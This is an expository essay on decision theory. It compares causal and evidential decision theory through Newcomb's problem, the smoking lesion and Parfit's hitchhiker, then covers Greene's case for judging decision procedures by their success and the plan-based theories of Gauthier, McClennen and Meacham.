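# Judging decision procedures across problems instead of single choices

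## Decision theories and the problems that divide them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she does not know everything that affects the outcome. Philosophers, economists and statisticians all work on it, and most of them agree that a rational agent picks the option with the best prospects, given what she believes and wants. Philosophers usually apply this idea to one choice at a time, but a smaller literature is about the method behind the choice. An agent who decides by a fixed method will use it in many situations, including some in which other people have predicted what she will do, so one can judge the method by how well it serves her across all of them.

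Which of these questions one asks makes little difference in most everyday choices but a large one in a small family of puzzles. These puzzles also divide the two main theories of rational choice, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT).

### Expected utility

A decision problem consists of an agent's options, the possible states of the world, the payoff of each option in each state, and the agent's beliefs. The states must be mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, so that exactly one is actual. An option and a state together determine an outcome.

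*Probability* here measures how confident the agent is that something is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Philosophers also call it credence. *Utility* measures how much she wants an outcome. The puzzles below state utility in dollars, assuming that the agent cares only about money and that each further dollar matters to her as much as the last. The *expected utility* of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of $500 and a 90% chance of nothing has an expected utility of 0.1 × 500 + 0.9 × 0 = 50.

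There is a trap in this, and it explains most of what follows. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, has the example of a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. She would like to pass and she would like to have fun, and her utilities are these:

| | She passes | She fails |
|---|---|---|
| She studies | 1 | −8 |
| She does not study | 5 | −2 |

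The student notices that the bottom row beats the top row in both columns. She reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she goes out. This is an appeal to *dominance*, where one option dominates another if it does better in every state. Her reasoning is bad because studying makes her more likely to pass. Suppose she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Then studying scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 and not studying scores 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

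The calculation used the probability of a state *if* she performs an act. CDT and EDT part over how to read that "if".

### The evidential and the causal formula

On EDT, a rational act is one that gives the best expected outcome conditional on its being performed. The expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = P(S₁ | A) × U(A & S₁) + … + P(Sₙ | A) × U(A & Sₙ)

Here S₁ to Sₙ are the states, U(A & S₁) is the utility of doing A when S₁ is the actual state, and P(S₁ | A) is the conditional probability of S₁ given A, which is the probability that A and S₁ are both true divided by the probability that A is true. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Newcomb's Problem* (2019) use the same formula with slightly different letters. The conditional probability measures how strongly the act is evidence for the state, so it is just as high when the act is only a reliable sign of the state as when the act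 causes it.

On CDT, a rational act is one whose expected causal effects are best, and a mere sign counts for nothing. There are several ways to write this down. The version by the philosopher David Lewis, as it stands in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, is

EU(A) = P(K₁) × U(A & K₁) + … + P(Kₙ) × U(A & Kₙ)

Each K is a "dependency hypothesis", a full account of whether and how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now. The student might consider three: she would pass only if she studied, she would pass either way, or she would fail either way. Her act does not affect which of these is true, so the formula uses unconditional probabilities where EDT uses conditional ones. If she assigns them probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, the causal formula gives the same scores as before, 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for going out.

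We can also describe the difference as one between two kinds of supposing, which the textbook chapter illustrates with an example. If we suppose that Germany did have nuclear weapons in 1944, we infer that something stopped Hitler from using them, perhaps sabotage, since we know that he never used any. But if we ask what *would have happened* if Germany had had them, the answer is that Hitler would probably have used them. An EDT agent supposes her own acts in the first way, by adding "I do A" to her beliefs and looking at what else is then likely to be true. A CDT agent uses the second kind of supposing. She keeps the past as it was, changes the act, and works out what would follow.

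The two theories agree as long as an agent's acts correlate only with things they cause. Separating the theories requires a case where an act is strong evidence of something good that it does nothing to cause.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised such a case in 1960. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party, and his 1969 article about it set off what the *Journal of Philosophy* called "Newcombmania".

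An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"), and she keeps whatever is inside. Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record guessed which she would do. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected her to take both. The agent knows all of this except what the predictor guessed.

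| | Predictor expected one box (opaque box full) | Predictor expected two boxes (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, states assumptions that most tellings of the puzzle omit. The predictor cannot see the future and relies only on evidence. The agent has plenty of time to think *after* the predictor has filled the boxes, and she may change her mind. If all her thinking came earlier, it might influence the prediction, and the puzzle would lose its point. The predictor is equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take two, and nothing the agent knows about herself should change her estimate of that accuracy. She will never play again, so she has no reputation to build.

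Let the predictor be right 99% of the time. An EDT agent reasons that if she takes one box, the box is 99% likely to be full, and if she takes both, it is 99% likely to be empty:

- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

One-boxing scores much higher, so she takes one box. She would do so even with a far less accurate predictor. If p is the predictor's accuracy, one-boxing scores 1,000,000p, and two-boxing scores 1,001,000(1 − p) + 1,000p, which simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p. The two are equal when 2,000,000p = 1,001,000, or p = 0.5005. An EDT agent therefore takes one box whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate.

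That low bar is relevant to the common complaint that nobody will ever face the puzzle. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, called it a science-fictional situation. Neal replies with detailed scenarios in which a predictor uses present-day methods and ordinary statistical patterns among people. The predictions are far from perfect but accurate enough for the two theories to disagree.

A CDT agent takes both boxes. Let q be her probability that the opaque box is full. Her choice cannot change what the predictor did earlier, so she uses the same q for both options. One-boxing has an expected payoff of $1,000,000q, and two-boxing has an expected payoff of $1,000,000q + $1,000. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever q is, so she does not need to know how accurate the predictor is.

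The dominance argument reaches the same answer without any probabilities. In each column of the table, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing. It pays $1,001,000 against $1,000,000 if the opaque box is full, and $1,000 against nothing if it is empty. A variation in Nozick's article makes this argument hard to reject. A friend of the agent helped to fill the boxes and has agreed to signal which choice would leave her better off. The friend will signal "both" whether the opaque box is full or empty. The agent knows this in advance, so she may as well take both boxes without waiting for the signal.

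But the student also appealed to dominance, and she was wrong. Is the CDT agent making the student's mistake? Schmidtz and Wright, in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, show how much depends on the choice of columns. Instead of "expected one box" and "expected two boxes", one can divide the possibilities into "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong":

| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
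|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

This is the same problem, but now neither row dominates. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, the figure Schmidtz and Wright use, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $900,000 and two-boxing has one of $101,000.

Everyone agrees that the columns should be independent of the act, and the student's argument failed because hers were not. But "independent" can mean *probabilistically* independent, as EDT requires, or *causally* independent, as CDT requires. Whether the predictor is right is probabilistically independent of the agent's choice, since the accuracy is 99% (or 90%) either way. It is not causally independent, because the prediction has already been made and the agent's choice determines whether it was correct. What is in the box is causally independent of the agent's choice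 but not probabilistically independent, because the choice is evidence about the contents. Each side can therefore accuse the other of the student's error, and the dispute can't be settled from the table alone.

Schmidtz and Wright side with causal decision theory when the agent knows that her choice does not affect the contents. She should then take both boxes, but an agent who cannot rule out some influence has reason to take only the opaque one. Others think that one-boxing is obviously right, often because one-boxers leave with so much more money. After fifty-seven years the field has no consensus. Neal argues for taking both boxes in every realistic version of the problem but makes an exception for a nearly perfect predictor, which he thinks would have to simulate the agent's thoughts. On a functionalist view of consciousness, an accurate simulation is itself conscious, so the agent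 could not tell whether she was the original or the simulation. The simulated choice causes the box to be full or empty, so in that case a CDT agent also takes one box.

### The smoking lesion

The smoking lesion problem is the standard reason to doubt EDT, which may appeal to someone who wants the million in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, take the problem from the philosopher Brian Skyrms and give it payoffs that match Newcomb's.

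In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause lung cancer. The two are correlated because an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and, 99% of the time, gives them fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer only 1% of the time. An agent who cannot find out whether she has the lesion is deciding whether to smoke. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

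The story comes from an idea tobacco companies promoted in the 1950s, that a common genetic cause lay behind both the desire to smoke and the disease. The companies presumably expected people who believed this to go on smoking, but it isn't clear that doing so would be rational under EDT.

The table is the same as in Newcomb's problem, with "no cancer" in place of the full box and "cancer" in place of the empty one. An agent might think she has an 80% chance of cancer if she smokes and a 20% chance if she does not, the figures that the textbook chapter uses for a similar case. By the evidential formula, abstaining then scores 0.8 × 1,000,000 = 800,000, and smoking scores 0.2 × 1,001,000 + 0.8 × 1,000 = 201,000. So it appears that an EDT agent should abstain, even if smokers were only slightly more likely to get the disease, because any gap of more than a tenth of a percentage point outweighs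 the $1,000.

A CDT agent smokes because she either has the lesion or doesn't, and giving up a pleasure won't remove it. Most people side with her in this case. The EDT agent seems to make her life worse to avoid bad news, even though she cares about whether she has cancer, not whether she has evidence of it. Nozick had a similar case, which Schmidtz and Wright retell. Joe knows that his father is either Stu, who died of a heritable disease, or Tom, who did not. Stu's disease was associated with a genetic leaning towards academic life. Joe would rather be an academic, but he considers becoming an athlete because that would make it less likely that he is Stu's son. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career on that basis.

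Defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defence". They argue that if the lesion works by making people want to smoke, the agent can already feel that desire. Once she has taken it into account, smoking gives her no further evidence about cancer, so EDT permits it.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

In Newcomb's problem, the CDT agent probably misses out on a million dollars, and in the smoking lesion problem, the EDT agent seems to give up a harmless pleasure. Followers of both theories do badly in a story from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

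A man's car breaks down at midnight in the desert. The only other driver around is a stranger. The man has no money on him, so he promises a large reward if the stranger will drive him home. But he cannot lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying the reward will be worse for him. He therefore knows that he would break the promise, and the stranger can tell that he knows it, so the man spends the night in the desert.

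It would be better for the man if he could decide, there by the roadside, to keep his word. Parfit argues that he cannot, because he knows that he will not pay when the time comes, and a person cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do. Parfit's target was the theory that each of us has most reason to do whatever is best for himself. The man in the story does nothing that is worse for him than the alternatives he has at the time. His disposition harms him, because he is never willing to act against his own interest.

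Yudkowsky and Soares tell a harsher version. The agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers her a ride into the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival and hand it over. The driver has no way to enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000.

Start at the end, with the agent safely in the city:

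- The CDT agent asks what paying would bring about. It would bring about the loss of $1,000. The rescue has already happened, and nothing she does now can undo it. She keeps the money.
- The EDT agent asks what she should expect given that she pays, and given everything she has observed. She has observed that she is in the city. The probability that the driver rescued her is 1 if she pays and 1 if she does not, so paying is evidence of nothing except that she is $1,000 poorer. She keeps the money too.
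- Back in the desert, each of them is clever enough to foresee this. Neither can honestly say that she will pay.
- The driver notices the lie, with 99% probability, and drives off.

The EDT agent refuses here, although she gave up $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, because she knows more when she chooses. In Newcomb's problem the opaque box was closed, so her choice was evidence about what was in it. In the city, her choice is not evidence about anything she doesn't already know. Similarly, if she could look inside the opaque box before choosing, she would take both boxes whether it was full or empty. She can foresee this, which leads to a strange result that the textbook chapter sets as an exercise. If the predictor threatened to show her the contents unless she handed over £100,000, she ought on EDT to pay, because once she had looked she would take both boxes, and taking both is a sign that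 the opaque box is empty.

A CDT or EDT agent who thought about the desert ahead of time would willingly commit herself to paying if she could. Once she is in the city without that commitment, she has no reason to pay under either theory.

One can ask two questions about an agent like this. The first is which act is rational given the facts as they now stand, when she is already at the cash machine or in front of two boxes that the predictor filled long ago. CDT and EDT, as usually understood, are meant to answer this question. The second is which way of deciding does well across all of these cases, including both the desert and the cash machine as well as the other puzzles. Yudkowsky and Soares take up the second question. They imagine an agent who will face Newcomb's problem and then the smoking lesion, and they measure her by the average utility she could expect if she met each problem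 repeatedly. By that measure, they expect an agent who takes one box and also smokes to do best. Neither CDT nor standard EDT recommends both choices, but Yudkowsky and Soares claim that their own functional decision theory (FDT) does. Under FDT, one should choose as if setting the output of one's decision function wherever that function is computed. Whether or not they are right about FDT, they are evaluating the agent's way of choosing rather than a single act.

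## Judging the act or judging the procedure

We could assess several things about the hitchhiker as she stands at the cash machine, and writers on the subject do not always say which one they mean.

- An *act* is what she does on one occasion, such as handing over the $1,000.
- A *plan* is a decision she makes beforehand about what to do later, such as "if he drives me to the city, I will pay him".
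- A *disposition* is a standing tendency to act in a certain way, whatever its origin. She might keep promises because of her upbringing, without ever having thought about it.
- A *policy* is a complete assignment of an act to every situation she might observe, including the desert and the cash machine.
- A *decision procedure* is a general method that takes a decision problem and returns a choice. One procedure yields one policy, but two procedures can arrive at the same policy by different reasoning.
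- A *decision theory*, as most philosophers use the term, is a claim about which acts are rational. Someone can believe CDT without working through the causal formula every time she decides something.

*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene, 2018) gives the fullest defence of judging procedures. Greene argues that the rational act in a given problem is the one recommended by the decision theory whose users do best in that problem, rather than the act that itself has the best effects. He calls theories in this spirit "success-first". Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham had already proposed some such theories, but Greene thought that they had not developed the case for them beyond slogans. He treats "theory", "rule" and "algorithm" as interchangeable, so an agent who "employs" a theory decides by a procedure that returns what the theory recommends. Many philosophers would distinguish theories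 from procedures, since a standard of rational choice need not be a method of choosing.

The inference from a good procedure or disposition to a rational act needs an argument. Chappell's *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* adapts a story that Parfit used against Gauthier. Tom always carries out his threats, and everyone can see this. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines his shoes. Joe shines them. Afterwards Joe takes a pill that makes him ignore all threats, whatever the cost. Tom can see this too, so he leaves Joe alone. One day Tom has a mental glitch and threatens Joe again. Joe ignores him, and the bomb goes off.

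Chappell concludes that it was good for Joe to have the disposition and foolish to act on it. Someone who judges procedures could answer that Joe took a good gamble and lost. But Joe was not gambling when he ignored the last threat, because he could see that ignoring it would get him killed.

### The decision theorist as a tester

Greene compares the decision theorist to an engineer who invents decision theories and a scientist who tests them. A pharmacist testing a drug takes the definition of disease as given. She varies the drug (the independent variable) and measures the patients' health (the dependent variable), while controlling for everything else. Similarly, the decision theorist takes the agent's aims as given and asks what promotes them. The decision theorist's experiments are thought experiments, and their results follow from the description of the problem.

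This reverses the usual order of work. In his doctoral dissertation, *Rationality and Success* (2013), Greene called the usual approach "axiomatic" because philosophers start from principles that seem intuitively right, build a theory on them, and only then look at how well its followers do. He called his own approach "reliabilist", after the view that a good way of forming beliefs is one that reliably produces true ones. He thinks it makes rationality useful for prediction, because we can expect rational people to do better once we allow for differences in the accuracy of people's beliefs.

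Greene's precedent comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling asked people to name heads or tails. A partner in another room did the same, and both won a prize if their answers matched. Both saying heads is as good as both saying tails, so under standard game theory, as Greene describes it, the players can only choose at random, which wins half the time. People do much better because a large majority say heads. If 85% do, for example, two players will match about 75% of the time (0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745). Schelling concluded that the best rule anyone can find is a rational rule, whatever its justification.

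The example supports starting from results instead of axioms, but I don't think it can be used to support testing theories instead of acts.

 A player who expects her partner to say heads does best by saying heads herself, and CDT agrees.

### Two ways to run the experiment

Greene uses a version of Newcomb's problem from the philosopher James Joyce. On Monday, a rich psychologist stops the agent on her way to the bank and offers her $1,000. He tells her that on Friday he predicted her answer, and that he paid $1,000,000 into her account if he expected her to refuse. Refusing corresponds to one-boxing, and the story makes it easy to see that refusing doesn't add any money to the account.

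An experimenter could vary either of two things:

- She can vary the *act*. She then holds fixed everything the act does not cause, including Friday's deposit. Everyone who accepts is $1,000 richer than she would have been if she had refused. This experiment measures what Greene calls the efficacy of acts.
- She can vary the *decision theory*. She takes agents who are otherwise alike, gives them different theories, lets the psychologist make his predictions, and compares their wealth. Agents whose theory recommends refusing tend to get $1,000,000, and the others tend to get $1,000. This experiment measures the efficacy of decision theories.

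Both experiments measure causal effects. Greene therefore thinks that treating Newcomb's problem as a contest between causal and evidential expected utility is a distraction. Someone can favour one-boxing on causal grounds if she is interested in the effects of theories.

### From beliefs to payoffs

One difficulty with running experiments on decision problems is that an agent's beliefs partly define the problem she faces, and those beliefs may be false. In his original article, Nozick said only that the agent has enormous confidence in the predictor. If the predictor is a fraud who always leaves the opaque box empty, one-boxers get nothing, but that does not show that they chose irrationally.

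Greene regards this as the largest obstacle to his approach. He deals with it by constructing an "experimental resolution" of the problem, in three steps:

1. Describe the agent's perspective in as much detail as necessary, including her probabilities and her beliefs about what causes what.
2. Imagine a situation in which those beliefs are accurate, so that her errors cannot affect the result. If she is confident that the predictor is right 99% of the time, then it is right 99% of the time.
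3. Work out how well each act, or each theory, does on average over many hypothetical repetitions.

For Newcomb's problem, this gives the familiar averages of $990,000 for one-boxers and $11,000 for two-boxers. Greene points out that philosophers already reason this way implicitly. Both sides say that one-boxers tend to be richer, which nobody could infer from the agent's confidence alone.

Greene does not claim that every problem has a resolution. An agent may divide her confidence among conflicting claims about what would happen, and these can be hard to turn into chances. He replies that this should not stop us from using a resolution where we have one, just as we use probabilities when we know them, even though in some decisions we do not.

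### The transparent Newcomb problem

In the transparent Newcomb problem, which goes back to the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, the agent learns what is in the opaque box before she chooses. In Joyce's story, the psychologist would tell her whether he had made the deposit.

If we vary acts, two-boxing wins again, because whatever the agent sees, she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. An EDT agent also takes both, just as she keeps her money at the cash machine. If we vary theories, one-boxing wins, because agents whose theory recommends one-boxing whatever they see will usually see a million dollars, while those whose theory recommends two-boxing usually won't.

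| What the experimenter varies and measures | Classic problem | Transparent problem |
|---|---|---|
| Acts, by their causal effects | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| Acts, by their correlation with payoffs | One box | Two boxes |
| Decision theories, by their causal effects | One box | One box |

One-boxers have long taunted CDT agents by asking why they aren't rich if they are so smart. The same taunt applies to EDT agents in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, so Greene denies that their winnings in the classic version vindicate EDT.

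The difficult case is the agent who sees that the box is empty. In *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of the volume containing Greene's chapter, Gallow retells the puzzle with cheques. An evil genius gives the agent an envelope and asks her for £1,000. The envelope holds a cheque for £1,000,000 if the genius predicted that she would pay, and one for £1,000 if not. The genius is right 60% of the time. Gallow reads Greene as defending payment even when the agent can see through the envelope that the cheque is for £1,000, so that paying would leave her with no gain.

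This would hardly ever happen with a nearly perfect predictor, but here it happens to four payers in ten. Agents who always pay still do better on average, getting 0.6 × 999,000 = £599,400, compared with 0.4 × 1,000,000 + 0.6 × 1,000 = £400,600 for agents who never pay.

An agent who pays only on seeing the large cheque makes either prediction come true, so the genius's record with other people does not determine what she will get. The story has to specify which choice the genius predicts. If it is what she would do on seeing the large cheque, she gets that cheque as often as someone who always pays, and she never gives up the small one. Her average is £599,800, which is £400 more than she would get by always paying. The argument for paying on seeing the small cheque therefore depends on a predictor who responds to what she would do on seeing the small cheque.

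### Why Greene smokes

A theory on which agents always give up small gains to get good news would do well in Newcomb's problem and badly in the smoking lesion. Greene uses the lesion case as a second test, and he thinks an agent should smoke whether we vary acts or theories.

The agent in the story believes that neither her choice nor her decision theory affects whether she has the lesion, so in the resolution a fixed share of people develop it independently of both. Suppose the share is 10%. At the cancer rates given earlier, 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 10.8% of people get cancer, whichever theory they use. With the earlier payoffs, people whose theory recommends abstaining average $892,000, and those whose theory recommends smoking average $893,000.

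An agent's theory influences the prediction in Newcomb's problem, but in the smoking case it influences only whether she enjoys smoking. This gives Greene a reason to combine one-boxing with smoking that doesn't rest on the intuition that abstaining is silly. An experimenter who measured correlations and let the lesion vary could get a different result, and would need something like the tickle defence to avoid recommending abstinence.

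### Ideal agents and limited ones

The resolutions so far assume that the agent has accurate beliefs and unlimited ability to calculate. Greene calls the study of such agents idealized decision theory. Non-idealized decision theory takes slow thinking and short deadlines into account. The experimenter specifies a set of problems, the agent's cognitive abilities and a time limit, then looks for the theory with the best weighted average of success across the problems.

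Acts are a poor variable for this second kind of study because an act has the same results however the agent arrived at it. The best act is therefore the same for a slow thinker as for a fast one, but a theory that takes an hour to apply is no use to someone with a minute to decide. Greene counts it as an advantage of his approach that we could study theories in both cases. The advantage is modest, since a causal theorist can accept that limited agents need good methods and still judge the ideal agent by her acts.

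### Should rationality hold an agent back?

Greene varies theories mainly because weakness, false beliefs and bad luck can all keep people from getting what they want, and it would be odd if being rational did too. If we hold people's goals fixed and equalize their abilities, beliefs and luck, those who still tend to do best should be the most rational.

This cannot hold in every case. Chappell imagines a demon who tortures everyone above some minimal level of rationality, and everyone should agree that rationality is a hindrance there. Greene excludes such cases because the payoffs depend on how the agent thinks instead of on what she does or would do. He argues that Newcomb's problem is different because the predictor rewards predicted one-boxing, whatever the reasoning behind it.

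In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis gave the causal theorist's answer to the taunt. He argued that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because the million wasn't there when they chose. The predictor had reserved the riches for people it expected to choose irrationally.

Lewis admitted that one-boxers could consistently reject this. He imagined a predictor who changes sides and announces that he will now leave a million for whichever choice is irrational by the evidential standard. The story contradicts itself, because once the agent believes him, that choice becomes excellent evidence of a million and is therefore rational by the evidential standard. So an EDT agent need not accept that she could knowingly face a choice where only the irrational option is evidence of riches, and Lewis called the result a standoff. His proof does not apply to the transparent problem.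 There she has already seen the contents, so neither option is evidence of anything, but agents like her still tend to end up poor.

A causal theorist can say that the one-boxer was lucky to find a full box, and that a fair comparison would give both agents the same boxes. The two-boxer would then always leave with $1,000 more. Greene lets the contents differ because he regards them as an effect of each agent's theory. But this assumes that theories are what we should be testing, so the thought about hindrance cannot show that they are. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* develops a causalist alternative through a debate between a one-boxer and a two-boxer. The two-boxer concludes that the sign of rationality is the wealth an agent creates over the long run, which may differ from the wealth she has.

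### When an agent adopts a theory

An experiment on acts starts when the agent can act. Greene says that an experiment on decision theories starts when the agent can adopt a theory, and that it includes all the effects from then on.

Greene concedes that this excludes some predictions. If the predictor made its prediction before the agent was born, no theory she adopts can have influenced it. An experimenter could still compare the effects of producing different kinds of agent, but Greene thinks this would test an "agent generator" and not the agent's own rationality. So his argument for one-boxing does not extend to this case, even if the agent is just as confident in the predictor. This fits his treatment of smoking, since a prediction made before her birth is like the lesion in that it correlates with her choice but is not affected by her theory.

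The timing of adoption is also a problem within a single lifetime. Suppose the psychologist makes his prediction on Friday and the agent first adopts a one-boxing theory on Sunday. Adopting it then costs her $1,000. Greene can say that she should have adopted it earlier, but by Monday it is too late to do that. Moreover, most people never adopt a decision theory on any particular day. *Coherent Care*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests a different unit of assessment. It describes an agent as a collection of related decisions with a continuity of purpose, and rejects the idea that a decision problem is a single point of decision. Assessing agents this way might not require a date of adoption.

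### What is open to the agent now

*Newcomb University*, a short play by Elga (2020), presents the causal theorist's position unflatteringly. Professor Causey works in a building whose electrical outlets scan the brain of anyone who approaches. If an outlet predicts that he will touch it, he gets a shock if he does and a worse shock if he doesn't. If it predicts that he won't, touching it plays a pleasant melody and leaving it alone does nothing. Touching is better in either case, so Causey touches every outlet and gets a shock every time. Children and first-year students leave the outlets alone and don't get shocked.

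In a footnote, Elga lists replies that Causey could make. For someone like him, the available outcomes typically all include a shock, and he chooses the milder one. Everyone can agree that he would do well to become someone who leaves outlets alone. Perhaps we should criticize him for failing to do so, or for continuing to work there, but neither criticism counts against CDT. Changing his character is an act with its own effects, and CDT can recommend it when he has the opportunity, but when he is standing at the outlet, his options are to touch it or not.

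Gallow's review describes a case that challenges the distinction between judging an act and judging a procedure. An agent must drink one of two vials. A genius has predicted which one the agent will choose and put poison in it. Her predictions are right 60% of the time. For a tiny fee, the agent can let a coin decide, and the genius cannot predict how the coin will land.

On Joyce's version of CDT, the agent deliberates until she finds the two vials equally attractive and then picks one arbitrarily. Each vial then seems to her 50% likely to be poisoned, so the coin is not worth the fee. But if she must first decide whether to use the coin or let her future self pick, she should pay for the coin, according to CDT, because her future self's pick is 60% likely to be the poisoned vial. Gallow, who describes himself as a lapsed causal decision theorist, cannot see why the same arbitrary pick should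 be evaluated differently in the two cases.

Greene discusses a similar case in which Death has predicted where the agent will go, and she can pay $1 to let a coin choose her destination. About half of those who pay survive, and nearly everyone else dies. He says that if we are testing decision theories, we want one that recommends paying. He is less sure that the *act* of paying is efficacious, since going to a city because of a coin has the same effects as going there without one, except that it costs a dollar.

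## Theories that choose a plan and then follow it

Greene's experiments can only rank decision theories that someone has proposed. Several philosophers had already proposed some, and writers on the forum LessWrong later arrived at similar ones. Under each theory, the agent works out which plan would be best to have and then carries it out, even if another act would have better effects by the time she acts. The theories disagree about the point of view from which she should judge the plan and whether she must have made it in advance.

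### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that it can be rational for an agent to keep an agreement even when breaking it would benefit her more. He described a rational agent as a "constrained maximizer", who cooperates with people she recognizes as similarly willing to cooperate. He judged her disposition by its expected utility instead of judging each act. In his view, a disposition is rational if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as she would with any other. He also held that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it.

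Greene restates the proposal in terms of plans. An agent should do A if, at some earlier time, she would maximize expected utility by following a plan that involves doing A later. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the best plan available in the desert includes paying, so the agent should pay at the cash machine. In Newcomb's problem, a plan to take one box is best at any time before the prediction, because it makes the predictor likely to fill the opaque box.

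But the proposal leaves open which earlier time counts. An hour after the prediction, the best plan is to take both boxes, and once the hitchhiker is in the city, the best plan is to keep her money. So the rule can give either answer in each problem, depending on when we judge the plan.

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) uses a story adapted from Hume to defend acting on plans. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and her neighbour's in a fortnight. Both would do better if they harvested both crops together. The neighbour will help her if he expects her to help him in return. However, she is about to sell her farm and retire to Florida, where her reputation won't follow her, and she doesn't care what happens to him. Once her own crops are in, helping him would take work and bring her no benefit.

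The farmer is in the same position as the hitchhiker. She is a poor liar, so only a sincere assurance would convince her neighbour. If she always asks which act would now make her life go best, she can foresee that she won't help him. She therefore can't sincerely assure him that she will, and both farmers harvest alone.

Gauthier concludes that she should compare whole courses of action instead. The best course she can choose is to give the assurance and then keep it. Giving it and then breaking it would be better for her, but she can't choose that course, because giving a sincere assurance involves intending to keep it.

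One might reply that the farmer is doing as well as a rational person can, and that people who lie well or care about their neighbours are luckier. Gauthier answers, much as Greene later did, that rationality shouldn't limit a person in that way, since a rational person chooses among the acts possible for her.

By this time Gauthier had given up part of his earlier view, which implied that Joe was right to ignore Tom's last threat even though he knew that doing so would get him killed. According to Parfit (2001), who tells a different version of the story, Gauthier once accepted this conclusion but later held that it is rational to act on a disposition if we have reason to believe that acquiring it made our lives go better. As Greene describes the revised view, an agent should follow a plan only if following it leaves her better off than she would have been if she had never committed herself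 to it.

The hitchhiker still pays under this condition, because without her commitment she would be in the desert. An agent who committed herself to one-boxing before the prediction can also take just the one box, since she expects to find a million dollars that she would otherwise have missed.

Threats are a problem for Gauthier's later view. Suppose an agent's threats work nine times out of ten, each success wins her $1,000, and carrying out a threat after a failure costs her $2,000. If people know she always carries out her threats, she averages 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 2,000 = $700 per threat. On Gauthier's later view, carrying out a failed threat is irrational because it leaves her worse off than if she had never made it. People who know she accepts this view will ignore her threats, so she gets nothing. Gauthier conceded that no account of an agent's reasons can guarantee that acting on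 them will make her life go best, because she deliberates at different times and things look different at each one.

### McClennen's resolute chooser

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen offered an answer to when the plan should be judged. His "resolute chooser" looks for the plan with the highest expected utility, resolves to follow it, and then acts as she resolved. Greene compares the resolution to an anchor dropped at a particular time, since the chooser's later choices depend on how the plan looked then.

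This works well for the hitchhiker. The driver makes the offer while the hitchhiker is still in the desert, so she can resolve to pay. She can then promise honestly, and she pays when she reaches the city.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent who follows McClennen's theory can resolve to take one box if someone tells her about the predictor a week before the prediction. But in the usual story, she first hears about the predictor when the boxes are already in front of her. She has made no resolution, so the theory agrees with CDT and she takes both.

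The same difficulty arises for the hitchhiker if she is unconscious when the driver finds her. The driver knows her well, predicts that she would pay for a rescue, and takes her to the city, where she wakes up and learns what happened. An agent who would pay in these circumstances is more likely to survive, but a resolute chooser has no resolution to keep, because she was unconscious when she would have had to make it.

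Greene, following the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou, sees this as a general weakness. Any rule that requires an agent to have actually committed herself will sometimes do worse than a rule that has her act as she *would have* committed herself to act.

### Meacham's cohesive decision theory

Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, develops a rule of this kind while discussing agents who cannot bind themselves, that is, irrevocably commit to a future course of action. His main example comes from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time, at ever shorter intervals, so that he has offered them all after two minutes. Each piece is worth its share of the apple to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God expels her from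 Eden, which is worth −10.

Taking the next piece makes Eve slightly better off whatever she does about the others, because a single piece can't make the difference between taking finitely many and infinitely many. So she takes every piece and ends up with −9, although she could have had 0 by refusing them all. If she could bind herself, she would commit to taking some large finite number of pieces and stay in Eden.

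Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame the disaster on Eve's inability to bind herself, not on her decision theory. Meacham calls the general claim behind this the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves.

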